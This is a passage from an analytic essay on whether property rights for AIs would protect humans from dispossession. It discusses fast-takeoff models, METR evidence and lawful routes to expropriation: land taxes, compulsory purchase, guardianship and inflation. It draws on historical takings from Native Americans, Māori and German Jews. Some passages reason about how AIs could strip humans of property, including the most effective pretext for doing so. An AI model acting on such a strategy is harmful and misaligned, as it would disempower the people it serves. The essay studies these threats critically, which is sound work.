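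Assadi told Filan that he would put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent even if AIs got property rights, and at perhaps twice that if they did not. A large part of the remaining risk comes from a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or less.

### How AI research could speed itself up

The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AIs could do AI research. Better AIs would do more research, which would make AIs better still. Assadi relies on a model by the researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who use growth economics to ask whether this loop could produce a "software intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating even if the number of computer chips stays the same.

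The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is roughly how much AI work a given set of chips can do. If *r* is 2, doubling total research makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, total research must quadruple for efficiency to double.

Suppose AIs do all the research, and the amount they do each month rises in step with software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the doubling before it, but the AIs work twice as fast. It therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next three take:

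| Value of *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last until the AIs reach some physical limit. When it is below 1, progress slows down.

Estimates of *r* range from 2.5 to 5 for semiconductors but are usually below 1 for crops such as soybeans. Assadi most trusts an estimate from the chess program Stockfish, the lowest available for software, because it draws on a continuous record of changes to the program. The other software estimates use cruder measures of effort, such as the number of computer science degrees awarded in Britain. He thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that *r* for AI has recently been above 1.

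But developers have also been adding chips and data all that time. During a software explosion there would be no time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to generate their own training data. They may be able to do that for chess, but not for geography, which requires observing the world. Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 5 to 10 percent, rather than 50 percent, mostly because he believes a shortage of chips and data would stop the loop.

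### What the evidence of November 2026 adds

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart. It also reports that the November update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks and still finds exponential growth in some abilities.

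Doubling every four months means growing eightfold a year. That is very fast, but it is an explosion only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. The doubling time has shrunk somewhat, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated it at about 197 days over the whole record, but about 131 days for models released since 2023.

The trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The meaning of a doubling is also unclear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,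 although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time could therefore hide a change in how fast the underlying ability is growing.

Good evidence still supports the unevenness that Assadi relies on. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data on real work inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. Long horizons on tidy software tasks do not mean that AIs can already manage without people.

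METR's other finding bears more directly on *r*. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself.

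Some forecasters reacted strongly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that in 2027 an AI company will have AI researchers so good that it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

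The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024. OpenAI's progress on a broad index of benchmarks roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from such training later. If so, the doubling is weak evidence that AI research has begun to speed itself up.

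Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026), whose model Assadi used, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The pace doubled although the growth of computing power had not sped up, which counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel out any gain from extra research labour. But chips might still become a bottleneck later, and because their supply was growing throughout, nobody has yet observed the loop running on a fixed supply. Davidson thinks an explosion "could go either way".

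Assadi's 5 to 10 percent now looks too low. He reached it mainly by assuming that limits on computing power and data would severely constrain progress, and the best new evidence suggests that they constrain it less than he thought, at least so far. But that evidence does not show that *r* is above 1 on a fixed stock of chips, which the model he used requires for an explosion.

A fast takeoff could produce more than one superintelligence, because several companies might reach that level within weeks of one another. Their AIs would still have to deal with each other, but would have had little time to earn wages, buy assets or come to depend on human courts. They might well want some system of property and have no particular reason to keep the current one, in which people own most things.

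Assadi's argument has a timing problem even without an intelligence explosion. He and Filan discussed a future in which people and AIs work side by side for some decades. No country yet lets an AI own anything. Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if it doesn't keep accelerating after that. At three times the speed, thirty years of progress would take ten, and legislatures would have to grant AIs property rights near the start of that decade for AIs to have much to lose by its end.

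Assadi told Filan that any solution to a fast takeoff would be something other than property rights. He mentioned a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to make companies pay punitive damages if they come close to setting off an intelligence explosion.

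## How could people be dispossessed without any law being broken?

The blogger Roko thinks that secure property would protect people even after they had nothing left to sell. A critic answered online that AIs could take what people own without breaking any law, by voting for taxes that people could not pay. The critic said their flat had room for several hundred server racks, so a tax based on what the land could earn would be far more than they could afford. The critic added that AIs might even tax atoms, and that the carbon in a human body earns nothing for an economy run by AIs. Roko replied that such a tax would not be worth it for the AIs that voted for it, because others could later use the same method against them.

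The critic pointed out that young people could also vote to kill the retired and share out their savings. The critic thought they don't because they hope to retire, care about their parents, and would struggle to organise against the power old people have built up. Only the last reason would hold AIs back, and probably not for long if they were much smarter than people. Roko said that secure property lasts when nobody knows who will be powerful next, provided that everyone either dislikes risk or benefits from investment, trade and specialisation. When the critic asked how much risk aversion or benefit this would take, Roko answered only that larger and more advanced societies have tended to have stronger property rights.

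Roko's reply relies on the same fear as Assadi's argument. But Assadi was mostly writing about outright seizure, and a tax that applies to everyone may not frighten an AI that can easily pay it.

### A tax that treats every owner alike

Suppose a person with an income of $100,000 a year owns a house on a site that could earn $400,000 a year in rent as a data centre. If investors expect a return of 5 percent, the site is worth $8 million. The legislature then taxes every site at 90 percent of the rent it could earn, whatever the owner uses it for.

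| | No tax | 90 percent tax |
|---|---|---|
| Rent the site could earn each year | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Tax each year | $0 | $360,000 |
| Rent left for the owner | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Price of the site at a 5 percent return | $8 million | $800,000 |
| Seller's yearly income after investing the price at 5 percent | $500,000 | $140,000 |

The owner has to sell, because the tax is more than three times their income. A company with a data centre on an identical plot next door pays the same tax and can cover it from what the site earns.

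Moving would help only if the owner could find land that AIs did not much want, since the tax applies to every site. With $140,000 a year, the owner could not afford to live on any site worth more than that per year to an AI, even if all the money went to the tax.

The owner has lost 90 percent of the site's market value without compensation, along with the home, but not everyone would call this expropriation. If the owner bought the house for $500,000 before AIs wanted the land, they still sell at a profit. Followers of Henry George, the nineteenth-century economist who wanted to fund governments by taxing land values, would add that the owner did nothing to make the site valuable.

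### What courts would say about the tax

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A tax is not normally a taking. The tax scholar Glogower (2024) explains that a taking typically singles out a few owners or a particular piece of property, while a tax falls on a broad group and is paid in money. The site tax would easily qualify as a tax on both counts.

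Other clauses would not help the homeowner much. Equal protection rules out taxes that show "clear and hostile discriminations" against particular people or classes, but judges uphold most economic laws that serve a legitimate purpose, such as raising revenue. In 1916 the Supreme Court left open the possibility that a tax could be so arbitrary that it amounted to confiscation. But in 1953 it suggested that even a tax with a "crushing effect" on businesses that lawmakers considered unessential could stand if it also raised money.

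An older rule that Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states by population would hinder a national site tax. Even the narrow reading of "direct" that Glogower favours may include a land tax. The rule does not bind the states, which already let local governments tax land. It also would not prevent a flat federal tax on each human body, since the amount due from each state would be proportional to its population.

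A broader reading of the rule would also stop Congress from taxing gains on unsold shares, unless it divided that tax among the states by population too. Glogower objects that this protects the rich while leaving wages open to tax at up to 100 percent. In an AI economy, it would also protect people who lived on their shares.

The main American protection is political. In 1819 the Supreme Court said that the only security against abuse of the taxing power lay in "the structure of the government itself". A tax bill must pass both houses of Congress and go to the president, and it needs sixty votes in the Senate unless it goes through a special budget procedure. Glogower shows that both parties had to shrink their plans to pass recent tax bills. These hurdles protect people for as long as legislators depend on human voters.

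Europeans would have a somewhat better case. The European Convention on Human Rights protects "possessions" but expressly lets states collect taxes. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), a very high tax rate is not in itself a breach, but a tax that places an excessive burden on someone can be. In 2013 the Court ruled for a dismissed Hungarian civil servant who had paid 52 percent on her severance pay. The homeowner could point to a tax of 360 percent of income. But the Court objected partly because the Hungarian rate was much higher than the rate on other income, whereas the site tax has the same rate for everybody.

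### Compulsory purchase and tax debts

A government can also make an owner sell. The city of New London, Connecticut, wanted to redevelop 90 acres beside a new $300 million research centre for the drug company Pfizer. Nine owners refused to give up fifteen properties, including a woman who had lived in the same house since her birth in 1918. Nobody claimed the houses were in poor condition. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) that creating jobs and tax revenue was a good enough public purpose to justify taking the properties. The city still had to pay compensation, and it could not take land merely to benefit a favoured private party or use a public purpose as a pretext for doing so.

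Justice O'Connor, dissenting, asked who could claim to already make the most productive possible use of their property. She thought the state could now replace "any home with a shopping mall, or any farm with a factory", and that those with the most political influence would benefit. A government run by AIs could usually find a more productive use for a house.

A legislature of AIs could also force human landlords to sell to AI tenants. O'Connor's dissent describes an earlier case from Hawaii, where 22 landowners held 72.5 percent of the private titles on Oahu. The state transferred land from landlords to their tenants, and in 1984 the Court allowed it. O'Connor accepted that result because she thought such concentrated ownership harmed the public. AI legislators might see a similar harm if humans owned much of the land and did none of the work.

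Compensation is usually the market price, so compulsory purchase alone would take the homeowner's house but leave them with $8 million. If the site tax came first, the market price, and so the compensation, would be $800,000. The European Court of Human Rights once ruled against Finland for using one value to compensate an owner for land and another to tax its inheritance, but a legislature could avoid that mistake by using the lower value for both.

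An owner who falls behind on tax can fare even worse. A Michigan family called Pung refused to pay $2,242 in property tax after twice winning disputes over whether their home was exempt. The county had assessed the home at $194,400 and sold it at auction for $76,008. The family argued that the county owed them the market value, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026) that they were entitled only to the auction price minus the debt, provided the sale was fair. The buyer later resold the home for $195,000, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Michigan* (2026).

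The Court reasoned that owners can generally avoid a tax sale. The owner in the example could do so only by selling the site first. If they stayed for a year without paying the tax, and the site then sold for the same fraction of its value as the Pungs' home, it would bring in about $313,000. They would owe $360,000, so they would get nothing from a site once worth $8 million. AI bidders would probably push the price closer to $800,000, and the owner might then keep about $440,000.

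### Changing the rules of ownership

AIs could also change what counts as property. Guive Assadi notes that property law differed among the Roman Republic, Song China, eighteenth-century Britain and modern America. AIs could therefore revise it a great deal and still have what he calls secure property. They might have honest reasons to do so, because the present rules suit human strengths and weaknesses, as Roko's critic pointed out.

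If a land registry cancelled any title that its owner failed to reconfirm every minute, the rule would be the same for everyone. An AI could comply easily, but a person would lose their house the first time they fell asleep.

European judges would probably resist a change this crude. The European Court of Human Rights defines "possessions" independently of national law, and has protected even a home that its owner built without permission, so a government could not escape the Convention simply by no longer calling houses property. The Court gives states more freedom over planning, however. It has rejected complaints about total building bans imposed without compensation when the owners had shown no intention of building.

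Inflation is harder to challenge, because property clauses mostly protect the right to receive a sum of money, not what it will buy. At 10 percent inflation, a fixed pension loses half its value in a little over seven years and about 85 percent in twenty. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Slovenia and Serbia over foreign-currency savings from the Yugoslav period, but it did so because repayment had been delayed too long. Inflation hurts people who hold cash, bonds and fixed pensions much more than people who hold land and shares. AIs that held few fixed claims could vote for inflation and lose little.

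Finally, a court can find an adult unable to manage their own affairs and appoint a guardian to do it. The owner keeps the title, so the property clauses hardly apply, and the main protection is the right to a fair hearing. Judges today compare the person with other people, but a superintelligence might compare human adults with itself and find them no fitter to make bargains than children. People might even become richer under a good guardian, but they would no longer decide what happened to their land or shares.

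### Whether neutral rules would frighten AI owners

A land tax would cause much less of the fall in work and investment that Assadi expects after a seizure. Nobody makes land, so taxing its rental value does not reduce the supply, which is why many economists favor such a tax.

AIs would also have less to fear from a published tax rule than from a seizure, since each could work out what it would pay. Suppose people own 10 percent of the world's wealth, all of it land, and AIs own the other 90 percent, including an equal amount of land. A tax that removes 90 percent of the value of land takes 9 percent of the world's wealth from people and 9 percent from AIs. If the government gives all the revenue to AIs in proportion to their wealth, the average AI loses 10 percent of what it had and gets back 20 percent, so it ends up 10 percent richer. Seizing everything people own would have made it only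 11 percent richer.

A neutral tax can pay for spending that is not neutral, such as payments made only to AIs. As Glogower explains, Congress may collect taxes according to one pattern and spend the revenue according to another.

Some AIs would vote against this tax even if they had no fear of being dispossessed next, because any AI with more than about 22 percent of its wealth in land would lose by it. That is a real protection, and it is close to the usual defence of even-handed taxes. *Distinguishing Taxes from Takings* (2013), a post on a law blog, mentions the common view that the Takings Clause is a kind of equality principle that lets governments tax only even-handedly. However, it expresses doubt that politics alone will stop governments from disguising takings. And even-handed taxes protect a minority only if the majority owns the same sorts of things.

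Roko's reply works best where alliances shift. AIs that own chips might leave landowners alone if they expected to lose a later vote on a chip tax. But Assadi's own examples suggest that owners can tolerate high taxes, since he describes property as extremely secure in the Nordic countries, which have some of the highest taxes in the world. A sudden 90 percent tax on land would alarm investors anywhere, but one that rose by two percentage points a year would take 45 years to reach that level, and AIs would have plenty of time to move their savings out of land.

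### Taking most but not all

When Filan pressed Assadi on partial expropriation in their interview, they discussed Thomas Jefferson's plan for American Indians, who needed a lot of land because they hunted or farmed by land-intensive methods. Jefferson hoped that with modern farming they could live on much less, perhaps a tenth by Assadi's estimate, and that the United States could have the rest. Assadi described the plan as a "semi-coerced sale", with ploughs or training as payment and recognised borders around the remaining land. He thought it was economically rational but did not claim it was just.

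Filan asked whether he expected a war in which people lost something like 10 percent of their property. Assadi thought this much more likely if AIs had no property rights. He thought that AIs with property rights would earn more than people, invest the money and come to own most things anyway, so people would have no reason to fight. If people fought anyway, or denied AIs all rights, there might be "some kind of rectification of property" that left people with less than they were due but still with something. He also expected future wars and revolutions in which some people would lose their property, but thought this very different from the extinction that people usually fear from AI.

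Dispossession is very different from extinction. But Assadi's argument about fear is mainly against total expropriation, and he accepts that taking most of what a weaker group owns can be rational. The site tax is also partial, since it leaves the owner with a tenth. Partial losses can add up. If each generation of AIs found a lawful way to take half of what people had left, people would have less than a thousandth of their original property after ten generations.

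### Dividends, index funds and idle AIs

The government could instead pay the revenue out to people. *How to Count AIs* proposes taxing companies run by AIs and redistributing the money, especially to people who lose their jobs to automation. It suggests such taxes may do less harm than taxes on people, because AIs may have no clear sense of leisure and so less reason to work less when taxed.

This reply can reverse the result. If the land tax in the example above went entirely to people, they would end up with 19 percent of the world's wealth instead of 10, and those who owned no land would gain most. If the revenue were instead split equally among all people and AIs, people would receive about 0.1 percent of it, assuming the 8 billion people and 8 trillion AIs that Roko's critic imagined. *How to Count AIs* assumes that humans will keep the vote.

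Roko advised people to buy index funds, which hold shares in many companies, because an investor can benefit from growth without producing anything. People and AIs would then also own more of the same assets, so a tax on shares would hurt both. But people have to spend some of their returns to live. Someone with $7.2 million in a fund that returned 5 percent would earn just enough to pay the $360,000 site tax. If the tax then rose with land values, the return would not cover it the next year, because the owner would have reinvested nothing. Roko expected such funds to grow faster than land taxes unless land was especially scarce, which it might well be if AIs wanted it for data centres.

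Shares also carry legal risks. Another participant in the exchange warned that companies could dilute existing shareholders by issuing new shares, and that the most valuable future ventures might not accept outside investors. Governments can also cancel shares, as Slovenia's central bank did without compensation at several large banks in 2013 and 2014. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Slovenia because shareholders had no reasonable opportunity to challenge the decision or seek compensation, but it did not rule that a state may never cancel shares.

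Obsolete AIs living on their savings might be better allies, because they would have good reason to oppose a tax on savings or a rule against owners who do not work. They would have less reason to oppose a tax on living space, since they could move to a cheap site, run more slowly or switch themselves off for a few years, and they would not need farmland.

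## What happened to weak groups whose property the law was supposed to protect?

Governments have used many of these lawful methods. In the United States, New Zealand and Germany, groups that held treaties, court judgments, deeds or shares lost most of what they owned, often while judges and officials carefully followed procedure. Other owners rarely seem to have feared for their own property as a result. That counts against Assadi's view that working AIs would spare idle people to keep themselves safe. However, AIs might have reasons to be afraid that did not apply to the people behind these takings.

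### The Cherokees' victory in court

In 1790 Congress made it illegal for anyone to buy land from an Indian nation except through a public treaty with the United States. It did so partly because the new government had little money and no standing army, and had concluded that buying land was cheaper than fighting for it. Thomas Jefferson preferred to send soldiers against intruders on Indian land. He wrote in 1792 that a war on behalf of a few intruders would cost other Americans a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth.

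By the 1820s the Cherokees held land in Georgia and three neighbouring states. Most of their households produced more food than they needed, as Wishart (1995) found in *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal*. The Cherokees wrote a constitution in 1827, and Georgia's legislature responded by annexing their land, abolishing their government and courts, and setting up a process for giving the land to white citizens.

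According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, Georgia also banned white people from living among the Cherokees without a licence. It used the ban to imprison Samuel Worcester, a missionary who had advised Cherokee leaders on their legal rights. Lawyers hired by the Cherokee Nation took his case to the Supreme Court, which in 1832 struck down Georgia's laws and held that the Cherokees were a separate nation with legitimate title to their territory.

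Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. He wrote to a general that the decision "has fell still born". So many people criticised Georgia for imprisoning missionaries that the governor pressed Worcester, who was white, to accept a pardon, and he did so in January 1833. This outcry did not help the Cherokees. In 1835 a dissident group of them signed a treaty giving up the land, and in 1838 the army marched almost the whole nation to what is now Oklahoma.

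The Cherokees' largest loss from removal was land they were never paid for, followed by the farm output they lost by moving (Gregg and Wishart 2012, *The price of Cherokee removal*). As a share of one year's income, removal cost the Cherokees more than any major war has cost Americans.

### Was removal a bad bargain for the United States?

Guive Assadi argues that removing the Cherokees was irrational as well as unjust. He thinks Jefferson's plan for a half-forced sale was working in their case. When Jackson broke the deal, nations further west learned that they could not trust American offers, which made the Indian Wars longer and more expensive. Assadi blames the removal on racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land.

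Taxpayers across the country shared the high cost of removal, while the planters and settlers who had wanted the land got most of the benefit. Gregg and Wishart estimate that American taxpayers paid about 44 percent of the total social cost of removing the Cherokees. An exhibit text republished by the history site Bunk puts the cost of the wider removal programme at more than 40 times the original estimate, but also describes removal as a spectacular success at creating wealth. Planters used enslaved people to grow cotton on the land, and Mississippi and Alabama soon had more millionaires per head than any other state.

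It is harder to test whether mistrust made later deals more expensive. Some nations fought, including the Seminoles of Florida, whose war lasted from 1835 to 1842. Others went on signing treaties for more than thirty years after the Cherokee case, on generally worsening terms. Land also changed hands sooner where more settlers lived in neighbouring counties. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with Indian nations, and from then on the government took land by statute or presidential order. Nations with no good alternative could not hold out for the better terms or firmer guarantees that a bad reputation should have forced the United States to offer. Assadi may be right that Jefferson's plan would have been cheaper, but mistrust did not stop the United States from taking the land.

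The settlers' history also bears on Assadi's hope that AIs would police one another. When Filan pointed out that the United States could hardly have policed its own president, Andrew Jackson, Assadi answered that the country had a bad political system at the time, or voters with bad preferences. But Jackson was only part of the problem. In 1807 Congress had allowed the army to remove squatters, but the army rarely did. As the squatters grew in number, they gained political influence, and in 1830 Congress began giving them the first right to buy land they had occupied illegally.

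California's Indians lost their land in a similar way. In 1851 federal officials signed eighteen treaties in which more than 100 nations gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without compensation. One of California's senators explained that the reservations contained minerals and that the whole army could not keep miners out once digging became profitable. AIs that wanted to protect human property might face the same difficulty if other AIs were taking it and had a say in enforcing the law.

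### Titles that were easier to lose

Later American governments took much more land by changing how Indians owned it. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, officials divided reservations that tribes had held in common into private plots, usually of 160 acres or less, and sold the rest as "surplus". Many supporters of the Act were eastern reformers who thought private ownership would help Indians become self-sufficient farmers.

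Macmillan's *The Dawes Act and Indian Land Allotment* explains that the government held most plots in trust for twenty-five years to keep speculators away. After that, the owners could sell, but they also had to pay property tax, which cost many of them their land. Even during the trust period, according to the encyclopedia article *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*, officials often made owners lease out land that the officials judged they were not using productively. The rent was seldom good. The government often spent no more than $10 a year per person on farm equipment.

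Indian landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, a loss of about 65 percent. Another encyclopedia article, *Dawes General Allotment Act*, gives 52 million acres for 1934, or a loss of about 62 percent. The government had divided 118 of 213 reservations.

Treaties did not stop the United States from taking Native American land. In an 1867 treaty, it promised the Kiowas and Comanches that nobody could take more of their reservation unless three-quarters of their adult men agreed. Congress opened the reservation to settlers without that consent, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress had the power to override the treaty.

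New Zealand's Native Land Court did something similar to the Māori. In the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, the British Crown had guaranteed them undisturbed possession of their land for as long as they wished to keep it. From 1865 the court replaced shared, customary ownership with titles that settlers could buy. At first its judges usually named no more than ten owners for a block of land, and those ten could legally sell land that had belonged to hundreds of people. After 1873 the title listed every owner, but each could sell separately, so a buyer could acquire their shares one at a time.

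Going to court was also expensive. Claimants had to pay for surveys, lawyers and long stays in town, and many sold land to clear the debts. Those who stayed at home risked losing their land to a rival who did attend. Māori held about 80 percent of the North Island in 1860 and little more than a third by the early 1890s. Part of this loss came from confiscation during the wars of the 1860s and from direct government purchases rather than from the court. Settlers who bought through the court received titles that other settlers and banks accepted.

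### The Osage oil owners

The Osages of Oklahoma came closest to the position Assadi expects people to be in by 2100, because they lived largely on income from property. When Congress divided their reservation in 1906, the Osages kept common ownership of the oil and gas beneath it. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received an equal share of the income, known as a headright. By the early 1920s, the oil had made the Osages some of the richest people in the world.

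The headrights remained legally valid, but Oklahoma courts appointed guardians, often local white businessmen and lawyers, for Osages whom officials considered unfit to manage money. That judgment depended heavily on how much Indian ancestry a person had. In 1921 Congress limited most Osage adults without a certificate of competency to $1,000 of their own income every three months. Some guardians bought goods and sold them to their wards at inflated prices, and others stole from their wards outright. One government study estimated that guardians had taken at least $8 million directly from their wards' accounts before 1925.

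The inheritance rules did even more harm. A white man who married an Osage woman could inherit her headright, and some men arranged the murders of their wives' relatives so that several headrights would pass to one household. In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage people from inheriting headrights from anyone with at least half Indian ancestry. In 2011 the federal government paid the Osage $380 million to settle claims that it had mismanaged their money and resources.

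The Osages still own the minerals, so this was a partial taking. It came much closer than the Cherokee case to testing whether robbing rentiers damages an economy. Oil companies kept bidding for leases while guardians stole the owners' income, because the thefts did not threaten the companies' right to drill or reduce the amount of oil in the ground.

### Land that the law did not recognise as property

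The Tee-Hit-Tons were a group of about 65 Tlingit Indians in Alaska who claimed more than 350,000 acres. An 1884 law provided that Indians there "shall not be disturbed in the possession" of land they used, occupied or claimed. In 1947 Congress nevertheless authorised the sale of timber from the surrounding national forest, regardless of any Indian claims to it. The proceeds were to be kept in a special account until the claims were settled. In 1951 the government sold all the marketable timber on the Tee-Hit-Tons' land to a private company.

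The group asked for compensation under the Constitution. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the government owed them nothing. It held that the government had to pay for taking Indian land only if Congress had previously recognised the Indians as permanent owners. Otherwise they had only permission to be there, which the government could withdraw. The majority read the 1884 law as leaving things as they were until Congress decided who owned what. The dissenters thought Congress had meant to let the Indians keep everything they claimed.

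The majority relied on an 1823 case in which Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny". The potential cost may also have influenced the majority. In an earlier case, the government had warned that if it had to pay for unrecognised Indian title, pending claims with interest could come to $9 billion.

The ruling gave other American owners little to worry about because it did not change their rights. If AIs controlled the courts, they could similarly hold that human ownership had only ever been permission.

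Even a weak claim can be worth something if it delays a project that powerful people want. Native claims in Alaska remained unsettled after the Tee-Hit-Tons lost, and they delayed a planned oil pipeline. In 1971 Congress settled them by giving Alaska Natives about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion.

Tasmania is the extreme case, because its Aboriginal people had almost no part in the colonists' legal order. Assadi calls it the most plausible example he knows of a total expropriation that benefited the takers. By his account, rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, its people had lost many of their tools and skills, and they had no government that Europeans could negotiate with. British colonists killed many of them in the 1820s and early 1830s. The colonial government then sent most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died.

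The claim that negotiation was impossible is doubtful. In 1846 survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it. But they had no realistic way to enforce such an agreement in court.

Assadi told Filan that AIs may eventually be as far ahead of people as the colonists were of the Tasmanians, though by then AIs and people would have shared a system of property for a long time. But the Cherokees had signed treaties with the United States and won in its Supreme Court. German Jews had shared a legal system with their neighbours for much longer, as full citizens.

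### What "Aryanization" cost German companies

German Jews gained full legal equality in 1871. The Nazis drove them out of the economy, a process they called "Aryanization", by removing them from management and forcing them to sell or close their businesses. Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, studied the 655 companies listed on the Berlin Stock Exchange in 1932. People of Jewish origin held 15.8 percent of the senior management posts at these companies that year, and practically none by 1938.

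Most Jewish board members lost their posts before any law required it. A law of April 1933 removed Jewish civil servants, and some private companies used it as a pretext for dismissals although it did not apply to them. Joint-stock companies did not have to dismiss their remaining Jewish board members until a decree of November 1938. The Nazis mostly seized the share portfolios of Jewish banks and other large Jewish shareholders and passed them on without breaking them up. Many Jews who emigrated also lost a quarter of their wealth to a flight tax, which an earlier government had introduced in 1931 to stop rich Germans of any religion from moving money abroad.

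When companies lost their Jewish managers, their share prices fell by about 10 percent compared with those of other firms, and were still lower ten years later. On average, 22 percent of these companies' managers had been Jewish. Huber and colleagues estimate that a firm losing all its managers would have lost about 37 percent of its value. Across all listed companies, the average firm lost 14 percent of its managers and so about 5 percent of its value. The total loss was roughly 1 billion Reichsmarks, or 1.8 percent of Germany's national product in 1933.

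Most of this cost came from losing skilled people, though it resembles what Assadi expects from an attack on property. Share prices fell only at firms where Jews had made up a large proportion of the university-educated managers or had provided many of the connections to other companies.

Investors reacted differently to attacks on owners. Some firms, such as the department store company Leonhard Tietz, were widely known as Jewish businesses. Their share prices hardly moved in 1933 and 1934, fell after the government began to target the firms in 1935, and reached their lowest point in 1939. By 1943, when non-Jews had taken over all of the firms, the prices had fully recovered. Investors apparently did not expect the government to target the new owners too.

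Huber and colleagues also checked whether firms suffered when others in their industry or region lost Jewish managers. The estimated effects were slightly negative but not statistically significant. The test compares German firms with one another, so if the persecution had frightened every investor in Germany equally, all share prices would have fallen together and the test would have missed it. Share prices in a wartime economy under heavy state control are also an imperfect guide to what investors believed.

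Other evidence suggests that non-Jewish investors were not very frightened. In 1936 and 1937 the Nazi government sold its holdings in several large banks back to private investors, who bought them even though the state was openly robbing Jews.

### Did other owners take fright?

Alexis de Tocqueville saw Choctaws crossing the Mississippi in 1831 after the government had forced them off their land. In 1840, two years after the army rounded up the Cherokees, he wrote that Americans loved property more keenly than any other people, and that the majority in no other country showed less interest in ideas that threatened it. White Americans kept buying land, borrowing against it and building on it. Buyers even became too confident, and a land boom ended in the financial panic of 1837.

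Targeted takings may still have done general damage in these cases. Nobody measured how safe owners felt in Georgia in 1838, and these economies might have grown faster if their governments had kept their promises. But none of them suffered anything like the collapse that Assadi describes under War Communism, when the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone. If robbing one group usually frightened all owners, we should see some sign of it in at least one of these countries.

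Fear spread among people who resembled the victims. About 304,000 of Germany's 522,000 Jews managed to leave before the war, and by Assadi's own account, western Indian nations learned from what happened to the Cherokees. Other owners had reason to feel safe because the takers picked their victims by ancestry. A white farmer in Georgia, for example, knew that the taking of Cherokee land would never extend to him.

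An AI would never become a human either, so these cases suggest that other AIs might feel quite secure if AIs took property from people because they were human. An AI that expected to become obsolete would have much more reason to worry if the property were taken because its owners were idle, as Assadi argues. AIs planning to dispossess people would therefore do better to do it on the ground that they are human, which would give the AIs the same property while alarming fewer of their allies.

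The comparison with AIs is weak in several ways, and some of the differences make the outlook for people worse. Most of these groups did valuable work, which the takers lost by driving them out. The Cherokees grew surplus food, for example, and Jewish managers ran large companies. People who produced nothing would lack even that protection, because AIs would lose no work by driving them out.

Other differences favour Assadi's argument. Many of the people who took property acted from hatred or ideology, which AIs may not share. Assadi accepts that an AI that saw people as Jackson saw Indians would be dangerous even with property rights. AIs might also think further ahead than nineteenth-century settlers did, and they would have much better reason to expect that something stronger would replace them. But many settlers and guardians did not need to hate anyone to take property, because they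 wanted land or money and could see that nobody would stop them.

Historians also remember these cases because the law failed so badly, so the cases cannot tell us how often it fails.

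## Which groups kept their property after losing power, and for how long?

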